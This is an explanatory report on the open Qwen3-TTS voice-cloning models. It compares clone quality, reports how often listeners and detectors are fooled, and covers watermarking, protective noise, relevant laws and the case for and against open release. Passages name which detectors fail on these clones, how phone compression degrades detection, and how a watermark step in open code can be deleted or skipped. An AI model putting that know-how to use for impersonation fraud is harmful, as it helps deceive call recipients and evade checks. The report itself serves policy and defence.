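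The choice of network also affects how Qwen3-TTS ranks against other open models. On VCTK, Jin and colleagues found its clones closer to the real speaker than those of dots.tts, a newer open model, with scores of 0.62 for Qwen3-TTS and 0.57 for dots.tts. Xiang and colleagues found the reverse on difficult English texts, with 0.66 for Qwen3-TTS and 0.76 for dots.tts. The two tests used different material and different networks. Jin and colleagues used an ECAPA-TDNN network, the same design as Qwen3-TTS's own speaker encoder, which might favour its clones. Until someone tests both models on the same recordings with several networks, or with listeners, it is unclear which copies voices better.

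Newer commercial systems have also come out since the comparison in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*. On the difficult texts, Qwen3-TTS still beats ElevenLabs v3 easily on speaker similarity, but MiniMax's Speech 2.8 scores higher than Qwen3-TTS in both languages, with 0.75 in Chinese and 0.72 in English.

Qwen3-TTS is still very competitive on accuracy among models that anyone can download. In Xiang and colleagues' test of cloning, where the cloned voice speaks the same language as the sample, it makes fewer errors than dots.tts, VoxCPM2 and CosyVoice 3 in seven of its ten languages. VoxCPM2 does better in the other three, which are Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. It is also better at long readings, with error rates of 0.54% in Chinese and 3.20% in English, so it is worth trying for audiobooks.

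Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS has also done well with listeners. Artificial Analysis plays people two clips without naming the systems and ranks the systems by which clips people prefer. On 16 July 2026, Alibaba's model was first with an Elo score of 1,237, based on 1,427 samples. Its lead over Simba 3.2 was within the margin of error, so the two were effectively tied. The ranking compares the companies' built-in voices and doesn't test cloning. It also doesn't show how good the downloadable Qwen3-TTS models are, because they have different voices and generate sound in a different way.

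## Can people or software tell its clones from real speech?

People who hear a Qwen3-TTS clone next to a real recording of the same sentence usually pick out the clone, though they are wrong much more often than with clones from other open models. Free detectors trained on older fakes do little better than guessing. Newer commercial detectors seem to catch nearly all of its clones in clean audio, but they are largely untested on phone audio.

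### What listeners heard

Baroudi and colleagues, who also scored the quality of the clones, ran a forced-choice test on their meeting recordings. In each round, a listener could replay a real clip and a cloned clip of the same sentence, and had to pick the real one. The fooling rate is the share of rounds in which the listener picked the clone. A rate of 50% would mean that listeners could not tell clones from real speech.

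The last four columns show how often the clones fooled an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| System | Listeners, meetings | Gemini, meetings | Gemini, emotional dialogue | Gemini, air traffic control | Gemini, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, embedding | 35.6% | 11% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen3-TTS, in-context | 27.0% | 12% | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| Chatterbox | 9.0% | 11% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
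| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |

A fooling rate of 35.6% is closer to 50% than it may look. Suppose that a listener either recognises the clone or guesses, and that half the guesses are wrong. Then:

share of clones recognised = 1 − 2 × fooling rate

On that assumption, the listeners recognised 29% of the embedding clones and 46% of the in-context ones, compared with 82% for Chatterbox and 98% for F5-TTS.

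The test had only three listeners, all entry-level annotators at the same workplace, and they judged 100 pairs per system. (The number of pairs for the embedding must have been slightly different, since 35.6% of 100 isn't a whole number.) Treating the pairs as independent gives 95% ranges of about 27% to 45% for the embedding, 19% to 36% for in-context cloning and 5% to 16% for Chatterbox. Qwen3-TTS's lead over the other models is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of clips, but the test is too small to show which of its two cloning methods is more convincing. The ranges also don't cover differences between listeners, which can't be estimated from three people.

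Afterwards, the listeners described what had given the clones away:

- All three mentioned background and channel sounds, such as other people talking or the beeps around a radio message, which only the real recordings had.
- All three noticed the pacing. Real speakers sped up, slowed down and followed the punctuation, while the clones usually kept a steady rate.
- Two missed the sound of breathing and microphone noise.
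- Two found the clones emotionally flatter in the acted dialogues.

Background sound is a poor cue outside a test like this one, because it is unrelated to the voice and a clone in a quiet setting wouldn't be expected to have any.

Someone who answers a phone call also has a harder task than these listeners, because they hear only one voice, have no real recording of the same sentence to compare it with, and haven't been told to expect a fake. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, cites research in which listeners identified current synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time. The three work for a company that sells a detector, and the figure isn't specific to Qwen3-TTS.

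### Can an AI judge or a score replace the listeners?

On the same meeting recordings, Gemini judged Chatterbox about as convincing as Qwen3-TTS, although Qwen3-TTS fooled the listeners three to four times as often as Chatterbox did. Of the clones that had fooled a listener, Gemini classified at most 17% as real.

Gemini's low fooling rates are weak evidence that it is better at detecting clones, because of how Baroudi and colleagues calculated them. They had Gemini judge every pair in both orders but reported only the results with the real clip first, so a judge that always named the second clip as the fake would get a perfect score. Reversing the order changed Gemini's answer on up to 43% of pairs.

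Baroudi and colleagues' overall quality score was also a poor predictor of which systems fooled listeners on meeting speech, but its component scores varied widely in how well they predicted this. In the table, 1 means that a score ranks the five systems in the same order as the fooling rate, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score | Rank correlation with fooling listeners |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility and sound quality | 0.90 |
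| Overall | 0.20 |
| Speaker | −0.70 |

The negative result matters most because developers usually advertise voice cloning by its speaker-similarity scores. F5-TTS had the highest speaker-similarity score on the meeting recordings but fooled listeners in only 1% of rounds, so a clone can evidently have the right voice and still sound artificial. With only five systems, however, even a correlation of 0.90 or more would occur by chance about once in 24 times.

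Individual measures partly matched the cues that listeners named. In a separate set of meeting clips, differences in background noise (0.77) and duration (0.71) correlated fairly well with the fooling rate, but a measure of emotion hardly did (0.11). These figures are rough, since the paper reports only four data points.

### How a detector learns

A spoofing detector is usually a neural network trained on recordings labelled real or fake, so that it learns to score the two differently. It classifies each clip by whether the score falls above or below a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more fakes also flags more real speech, so researchers often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings flagged. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

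A detector can use any difference between the real and fake recordings it is trained on, including ones unrelated to speech synthesis. Many free detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. Its training set has 20 real speakers and fakes from only six systems, according to *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* (Maciejko, 2026). Selvarajan and colleagues point out that those systems date from 2018 or earlier. A detector trained on this material learns the flaws of six old systems and the sound of one set of studio recordings. Qwen3-TTS, which builds its audio from 16 speech tokens per frame, may have none of those flaws.

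Training detectors on more recordings of the same kind doesn't reliably improve them. In *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026), detectors trained on half of one collection did about as well as those trained on all of it. Detectors trained on the largest collection in the comparison did worse on unfamiliar fakes than those trained on smaller collections that covered more ways of generating speech.

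In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors on fakes from ten recent systems, including Qwen3-TTS. The best detector had an EER of 29%, and five had EERs near or above 50%. The worst, at 58%, tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. Sharma and Wang suggest that it had learned an incidental cue, such as a pattern of silences, that was reversed in the new recordings.

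### AASIST

AASIST is a small, widely used detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. Baroudi and colleagues ran it as distributed, with its default threshold, on 100 pairs for each combination of system and recording type. A detector is useful only if it flags clones clearly more often than real recordings.

| Recordings | Real recordings flagged | Qwen3-TTS, in-context | Qwen3-TTS, embedding | XTTS-v2 |
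|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 19% | 39% | 6% | 86% |
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% | 89% |
| Emotional dialogue | 14% | 10% | 8% | 91% |
| Air traffic control | 99% | 92% | 87% | 91% |

For Qwen3-TTS, AASIST passes this test in one of eight cases, the in-context clones of audiobook readers. In the other seven, it flags real people more often than the clones. It easily catches XTTS-v2 clones except on the radio recordings, and people recognise them easily too. F5-TTS clones fooled people even less often, yet AASIST caught only 36% of the meeting clips. How convincing a clone sounds to people is therefore a poor predictor of whether software will catch it.

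AASIST flagged 99% of the genuine air traffic control transmissions as fake. Baroudi and colleagues attribute this to the noisy, narrow radio channel, which makes the transmissions sound very different from the studio speech that AASIST was trained to classify as real. The same effect probably explains the meeting results. The clones lack the noise of the meeting room, so they resemble studio speech more than the real recordings do.

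Baroudi and colleagues also conclude that no threshold would make AASIST work on radio, but this doesn't follow from their results, which cover only one threshold. On meetings, the gap between 1% and 17% suggests that AASIST's scores do distinguish clones from real speech, but in reverse.

### Nine detectors, 18 voice cloners

The EER avoids the problem of a badly chosen threshold. Jin and colleagues measured it for nine detectors on 300 real recordings and 300 clones from each model, using ten speakers. Qwen3-TTS had a median EER of 41.3%, the highest of the 18 models in their main comparison. At that rate, a detector misses 124 of the 300 clones and flags 124 of the 300 real recordings as fake.

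The table compares Qwen3-TTS with MGM-Omni, another open model that is hard to detect, and with XTTS-v2.

| Detector | Qwen3-TTS | MGM-Omni | XTTS-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECAPA | 25.7% | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 26.7% | 31.7% | 7.7% |
| SQ-LLM | 28.7% | 30.0% | 8.3% |
| TCM-ADD | 35.3% | 34.7% | 1.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 41.3% | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| Wav2Vec2-ECAPA | 41.3% | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| XLSR-SLS | 46.0% | 29.0% | 1.3% |
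| RawNet2 | 47.3% | 55.0% | 2.3% |
| AASIST | 49.3% | 61.7% | 9.7% |
| **Median** | 41.3% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| **Mean** | 38.0% | 41.7% | 7.6% |

Qwen3-TTS ranks as the hardest model to detect only when models are compared by median EER. MGM-Omni has a higher mean EER and a higher EER on seven of the nine detectors, so Qwen3-TTS is better described as one of the hardest models to detect.

The detector HuBERT-ECAPA makes about half as many errors on Qwen3-TTS as another detector, AASIST, but it is still wrong about a quarter of the time. The test may make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because two-thirds of the clones use scripts from scam calls, while the real speakers read ordinary short sentences. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could affect the scores.

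### Do better-trained detectors catch it?

All these detectors were free research models that nobody had retrained for the test, so the results show how well old detectors work as downloaded, not the best that detection can achieve.

The most direct evidence on Qwen3-TTS comes from Resemble AI, which sells a detector called DETECT-3B-Omni. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested the detector on 5,120 real clips and 5,120 clones from eight models, including the 1.7B and 0.6B versions of Qwen3-TTS. It caught about 99.5% of the clones and wrongly flagged about 3% of the real clips.

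They don't give results for each model, but their design sets a limit on how badly the detector can have done. Each model produced 640 clones, so 1,280 came from Qwen3-TTS. The detector missed about 25 clones in total. Even if all of them were from Qwen3-TTS:

25 ÷ 1,280 = 2%

The detector therefore caught at least about 98% of the Qwen3-TTS clones, but this was a company's test of its own product. The detector may also have relied on differences in audio format. The real clips were stereo recordings with 48,000 samples per second, whereas Qwen3-TTS produces 24,000, and Müller and colleagues don't mention converting them to a common format. They write that the detector hadn't seen these clips in training, but it may have seen others from Qwen3-TTS.

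An outside benchmark from Podonos, a company that evaluates speech systems, supports the general picture. Podonos keeps the correct answers to its test secret and converts both real and fake clips to a mix of six file formats. The table shows some of the 28 systems in its October 2026 ranking, as reported by Selvarajan and colleagues, whose employer makes the top-ranked system.

| Detector | Correct | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed |
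|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS (Neural Defend) | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DETECT-3B Omni (Resemble AI) | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| pellav2 (Pella Research) | 95.82% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| AASIST | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% |

AASIST again does no better than guessing. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* likewise warns that detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 don't generalize to current voice cloners. But Reality Defender's result shows that paying for a detector doesn't guarantee a good one, and pellav2 can be downloaded. The fakes come from about 25 systems, and Podonos doesn't publish the full list, so Qwen3-TTS may not be among them. The real clips come from well-known public collections, which some developers may have used to train their detectors.

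Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calls use a cloned voice. At the error rates in the table, DETECT-3B Omni would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 2,500 genuine callers, while ARCAS would flag about 100 genuine callers.

None of this isolates the effect of training a detector on Qwen3-TTS, which would require testing the same detector before and after that training. *AffectDF* (2026) includes 6,000 Qwen3-TTS clips that could be used for it. The closest published figure comes from a 2024 study of similar fakes, cited in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026). In that study, training on speech rebuilt from tokens, rather than on older kinds of fake, cut the average EER by 41.4%. If Qwen3-TTS's median EER fell by the same proportion, it would still be about 24%.

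A detector that catches speech from one token-based model may miss speech from another. Singh and colleagues found that the detector XLSR-SLS was good at catching speech from models that generate one token after another. Qwen3-TTS also works this way, but XLSR-SLS had an equal error rate of 46% on it in Jin and colleagues' test.

### What a phone line does

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while Qwen3-TTS's audio can extend to 12,000 hertz. The line removes any trace of synthesis above 3,400 hertz, and compression alters the remaining audio.

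Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured how compression affects the detection of older fakes. The EER of a simple detector using 36 acoustic features rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test audio had gone through phone and internet-call compression. The EER of a version using only four of those features, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the other 32 gave no advantage on compressed audio.

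Sharma and Wang's test did include Qwen3-TTS. Reducing the fakes to phone-like sound quality raised the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 29.5% but lowered another's from 39.9% to 34.3%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers processed only the fakes, so a detector could score better by reacting to the processing instead of the synthesis. That would also explain why the best detector caught the fakes more easily after the researchers added noise to them.

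Podonos has released two phone-quality versions of its test, but Selvarajan and colleagues reported that no results were available yet. The commercial detectors' high scores therefore apply only to ordinary audio files, and the detectors could be considerably less accurate on phone calls.

Training on realistic calls should recover some of the loss. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes detectors trained on fakes that were fed directly into phone calls or played through a loudspeaker into a phone. According to a summary of the paper, this improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on a real-world test, compared with training on conventional datasets. It helped more than using a larger detector.

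## What limits the misuse of a voice cloner that anyone can download?

Almost nothing in the download stops someone from cloning a voice without permission. The licence has no rule about voices, the documentation describes no consent check or watermark, and Alibaba can't recall the copies people already have. The remaining limits are laws that mostly bind whoever uses or sells a clone, noise that speakers can add to their recordings, and detectors, whose reliability varies widely.

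### What the release changed

Free voice cloning existed well before January 2026. The open models that Jin and colleagues list include Fish-Speech and XTTS, both from 2024, and XTTS covered 16 languages, compared with ten for Qwen3-TTS. Qwen3-TTS differs more in its licence. Apache 2.0 lets a company build it into a product it sells, whereas the developers of XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS restricted commercial use of their weights. This difference matters to honest businesses, but a fraudster would ignore the licence.

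For misuse, quality and convenience probably matter more. In the small listening test, Qwen3-TTS clones fooled people far more often than clones from the other open models, and the browser demo needs no installation. Willison, who tried it on the day of release, wrote that everyone needs to understand how widely available cloning has become. Ronacher similarly warned in October that it wouldn't be very hard to trick someone's grandmother on a poor phone line.

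### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all cyber-enabled crime. The FBI's count also includes scams that used fake profiles, documents and videos, so it doesn't measure voice cloning alone.

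The closest figure is for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts those losses at more than $5 million, or about 0.6% of the $893 million lost to AI-enabled fraud. Investment scams account for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and some of them use faked voices or videos of well-known people. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people.

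The FBI warns that all these numbers may be too low. A victim who never realises that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI in the complaint.

The downloadable Qwen3-TTS models came out in January 2026, so they can't have been involved in any of the 2025 losses. No documented fraud case since then appears to have been linked to them, but this is only weak reassurance because victims rarely find out which software produced the voice they heard.

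### Safeguards in the download

Qwen's README, which Ecosyste.ms copied in February, lists no section on misuse and describes no watermark, consent check or acceptable-use policy. Users can supply the recording to be cloned as a file on their computer or a web address, so a clip from someone's interview works as well as a recording of their own voice. The documented procedure never requires them to state who is speaking.

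The code or the decoder's weights could still contain an undocumented watermark, but it would do little to help a bank or a victim unless Alibaba also gave them a way to detect it.

### Alibaba's hosted services

Alibaba sets stricter rules for people who clone voices on its servers. These rules appear in the Alibaba Cloud terms for Model Studio, its platform for developers; in the customer agreement of Qwen Cloud (2026), its international site for the same kind of service; and in *Custom Voice*, Alibaba Cloud's guide to its automated phone-call service.

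| Where the cloning happens | Whose voice the user may clone | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial in Model Studio | Only their own, never a third party's or a minor's | Results are for trial use only; users may not remove "AI-generated" labels |
| Qwen Cloud | Anyone who has given the necessary consent | No impersonation; users must label the audio where the law requires it |
| Automated phone-call service | Anyone who has given explicit consent, but no celebrities | The customer must comply with privacy law |
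| The user's own computer | No rule | Only the notice requirements of Apache 2.0 |

The customer promises to follow these rules, but Alibaba's documentation describes no step that checks whether they do. To clone a voice with the hosted version of Qwen3-TTS, a developer sends a recording, a name for the voice and an access key, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen voice cloning API Reference* (2026). The recorded person doesn't have to read out a consent statement, and the documentation doesn't mention comparing the voice with the account holder's. Alibaba does screen what the speaker says, and cloning fails if the recording contains political, pornographic or violent content. Creating a voice cost one cent, and an account could hold 1,000 voices.

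Alibaba Cloud's *Voice cloning*, the guide to its newer models, includes no consent step either. Creating a voice with Alibaba's own models is now free. Google runs a consent check before Gemini 3.8 TTS clones a voice.

Hosting does let Alibaba act after someone misuses a voice. It knows who pays for the account, and under the Qwen Cloud agreement it can investigate a customer, report them to the authorities and cut off access as soon as it gives notice. The customer never receives the model, only an identifier for a voice stored on Alibaba's servers, and that identifier works only with the model it was created for. If Alibaba deletes the voice or closes the account, the customer can no longer generate speech with that identifier.

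Anyone who has downloaded Qwen3-TTS can run it without an internet connection. Alibaba could take down its official pages, but that would only stop new downloads from them. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms, so people could lawfully go on sharing their copies.

Alibaba seems to have kept its newer speech models under this kind of control. Neither the launch report by 凤凰网科技 nor the current cloning guide mentions a download of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. If the model can't be downloaded, Alibaba can switch off its most accurate voice cloner, but not the older Qwen3-TTS.

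### What OpenAI and Microsoft did

OpenAI chose not to release its cloner widely. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, which copied a voice from a 15-second sample, and gave access to a small group of partners. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. A year later Voice Engine was still a limited preview. OpenAI has since offered custom voices to approved customers, who must upload a recording of the speaker giving consent, according to its developer documentation.

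Microsoft released VibeVoice openly in August 2025, with a spoken AI disclaimer and an inaudible watermark in the audio. Within weeks it removed the speech synthesis code from its repository, saying that people had used the tool in ways that didn't match its stated purpose. By then others had copies. Jin and colleagues included VibeVoice in their 2026 benchmark, and Alibaba compared Qwen3-TTS with it in its own test of long readings.

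In December 2025, Microsoft released a small real-time version of VibeVoice with ready-made voices in encoded form, but left out the part that turns a new recording into a voice.

Alibaba could have done something similar. Only two of its five models, the Base models, contain the speaker encoder. If it had released just CustomVoice and VoiceDesign, users would still have had nine voices and any number of invented ones, but no ready-made way to copy a real person's voice. Skilled developers might have trained a substitute encoder, but that takes far more work than uploading a clip to a web page. Withholding the Base models would also have meant losing the legitimate uses of cloning.

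### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that listeners don't notice and that software can find. In a simple version, the software adds a secret sequence w, in which every value is +1 or −1, to the audio x at a low volume α:

y = x + α × w

To check a recording, a detector that knows the sequence multiplies the two together, sample by sample, and takes the average:

score = average of (y × w) = α + average of (x × w)

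Speech is unrelated to the secret sequence, so the last term is close to zero and the score is close to α. Without a watermark, the score is close to zero.

For example, ten seconds of Qwen3-TTS audio contain 240,000 samples. Suppose that the speech has an average level of 0.1 and the watermark a level of 0.001, a hundred times lower. The last term will then typically be about:

0.1 ÷ √240,000 = 0.0002

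A marked clip scores about 0.001, five times as much, so the detector can tell it from an unmarked one. Practical systems use more elaborate patterns that are harder to hear and survive compression.

A watermark is hard to enforce on an open model because the user controls the software that adds the pattern. Adding it is usually a separate step after the speech is finished, so anyone who can edit the code can delete that step. A user can also skip it by accident. When Ronacher directed his cloned voice, his script called the model and the decoder directly instead of using the package's normal cloning function. If Alibaba had put a watermark in that function, his audio wouldn't have had one.

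A developer can instead train the decoder to include the pattern in everything it produces. Users then can't remove the pattern by deleting a single line of code, but a determined user could retrain the decoder or try to damage the pattern by passing the audio through another speech tokenizer. Making this change to Qwen3-TTS now would also leave existing copies as they are.

A watermark that users can remove is still useful because many people never change the default settings. Chatterbox, which is also open, watermarks its output by default. A bank that detected the watermark would have strong evidence that the voice was fake, though it could conclude nothing from the watermark's absence.

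### Adding protective noise to recordings

Speakers can also try to make recordings hard to clone before publishing them. Protective software uses a stand-in speech model to search for small changes to the waveform that people barely notice but that spoil the clone. To protect against other models, the changes must also disrupt ones they were never tested on.

Jin and colleagues tested four such methods against 18 cloning models, including Qwen3-TTS, using recordings of read English and plain random noise as a comparison. SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC were the most effective, disrupting most of the models. The researchers then tried to remove SPEC's protection with DEMUCS, a general noise remover. This helped slightly with some models, but in most cases the clones still sounded less natural and less like the speaker than clones made from untreated recordings.

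That result is encouraging, but DEMUCS was built to remove ordinary noise. Someone who wanted to defeat SPEC could train a noise remover on SPEC-treated recordings, which would probably work better. The protection also covers only the files a speaker has treated, not old interviews, videos posted by friends, or a call that the scammer records. Enkidu, another tested method, can treat live speech and might eventually help with calls, though SafeSpeech and SPEC were generally more effective.

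### Who does the law bind?

Most of the relevant rules apply to people who publish cloned speech, sell it, or use it to make calls. Few clearly apply to the developer of a general-purpose model.

| Rule | In force since | Developer of the model | Company offering a service | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Only if it also runs a service | Must label the audio | Must declare AI content when publishing it |
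| China's Civil Code, right to one's voice | January 2021 | Liable if it uses a voice without consent | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Must mark the audio if it supplies a complete system | Same | Must disclose deepfakes, except in private use |
| US ruling on AI robocalls | February 2024 | No duty | No duty unless it makes the calls | The caller needs consent |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | July 2024 | Liable if the tool's main purpose is unauthorised copies | Same | Liable for unauthorised use |

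China's labelling measures require services to add an audible notice and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer voice editing to remind users to get consent from the person whose voice they edit. These rules also cover firms that supply the technology to such services, but it is unclear whether publishing weights makes Alibaba one of them.

According to a presentation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the Civil Code protects a person's voice in the same way as their image, and developers need explicit consent before they extract a singer's voiceprint to train a model. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied the Code to an AI voice for the first time. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company that turned them into a synthetic voice. The court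 held that owning the recordings didn't give the media company the right to let others synthesise her voice. It ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan. The operator of the app that used the voice had to apologise but paid no damages, because the court found it wasn't at fault.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires audio generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later, but *You Talkin' to Me?*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the transparency duties as largely untouched by that change.

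FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, says the Act divides these duties between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use one. A company that builds Qwen3-TTS into a European audiobook app would be a provider and would have to mark the audio, regardless of what Alibaba did. A studio that used the app to imitate a real actor would have to disclose the imitation.

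Whether Article 50 applies to Alibaba is less clear. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements but not from Article 50. The weights alone are a model rather than a system, which might put them outside the Article. But Alibaba also published a package with a working web interface, which looks much more like a system. If Article 50 covers that package, the December deadline applied to it. The February README describes no marking.

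In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using such a voice. This gives the authorities a clear case against a company that makes unwanted robocalls with a cloned voice. It adds little against someone who pretends to be a grandson and asks for bail money, because that was already fraud.

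Tennessee's ELVIS Act goes further than most states' laws by also covering people who distribute software, but only if the software's main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Qwen3-TTS has many other uses, so Alibaba would have a strong defence. The version of the NO FAKES Act reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice. Its rules for tools are similarly narrow.

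Companies that sell particular voices face more legal risk. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed two voice actors to pursue claims under state law against Lovo, a company they accuse of cloning and selling their voices without permission.

### The case for open release

A downloadable cloner has advantages for people who depend on one. Someone who is losing their speech to motor neurone disease can record their voice now and keep using it for life. With a hosted service, that voice lasts only as long as the company supports it. Under its February rules, Alibaba deleted any cloned voice that its owner hadn't used for a year, and a voice created for one model won't work with the next. A patient with the weights on a laptop avoids both problems and has no monthly bill.

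Privacy is another reason. A voice identifies a person, and a local model doesn't need to send the recording anywhere. Qwen Cloud's agreement allows Alibaba to transfer customers' uploads to other countries. It also prohibits training on them without consent, and the Model Studio trial deletes the original recording after cloning. But customers have to trust Alibaba on both points, while users of a local model can prevent uploads by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

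Open weights also let outsiders find faults that a developer missed or didn't publish. Baroudi and colleagues found that one wrong word in a transcript can make Qwen3-TTS say things it shouldn't, a fault Alibaba's tests hadn't covered. Detector developers can also generate as many labelled fakes as they need, in any voice and language, before they meet the same model in a real fraud. Researchers can buy clips from a hosted service, but Qwen Cloud forbids customers to use its output to develop competing products and can end their access.

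The main argument against release is that these benefits come with a tool nobody can take back, and the harm falls on people who never chose to use it. Better detectors don't protect people who don't have them, such as a grandparent whose phone lacks one.

Defenders of open release reply that a fraudster without Qwen3-TTS would use another free model. That is largely true in 2026, so withholding this one release would probably have prevented little fraud. But the argument gets weaker when every developer relies on it, because each can point to the models already available while the best free cloner gets more convincing every year. Judging by the listening test, Qwen3-TTS was itself one of those improvements.

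Hosting doesn't fully prevent misuse either, as Alibaba's own service shows. A company that charges a cent or nothing for a clone and takes the customer's word about consent will mostly catch misuse after someone complains. A hosted cloner that required the speaker to read out a consent statement would prevent much more. An open release without the speaker encoder would too, but people who need to clone their own voice would then have to use a hosted service.
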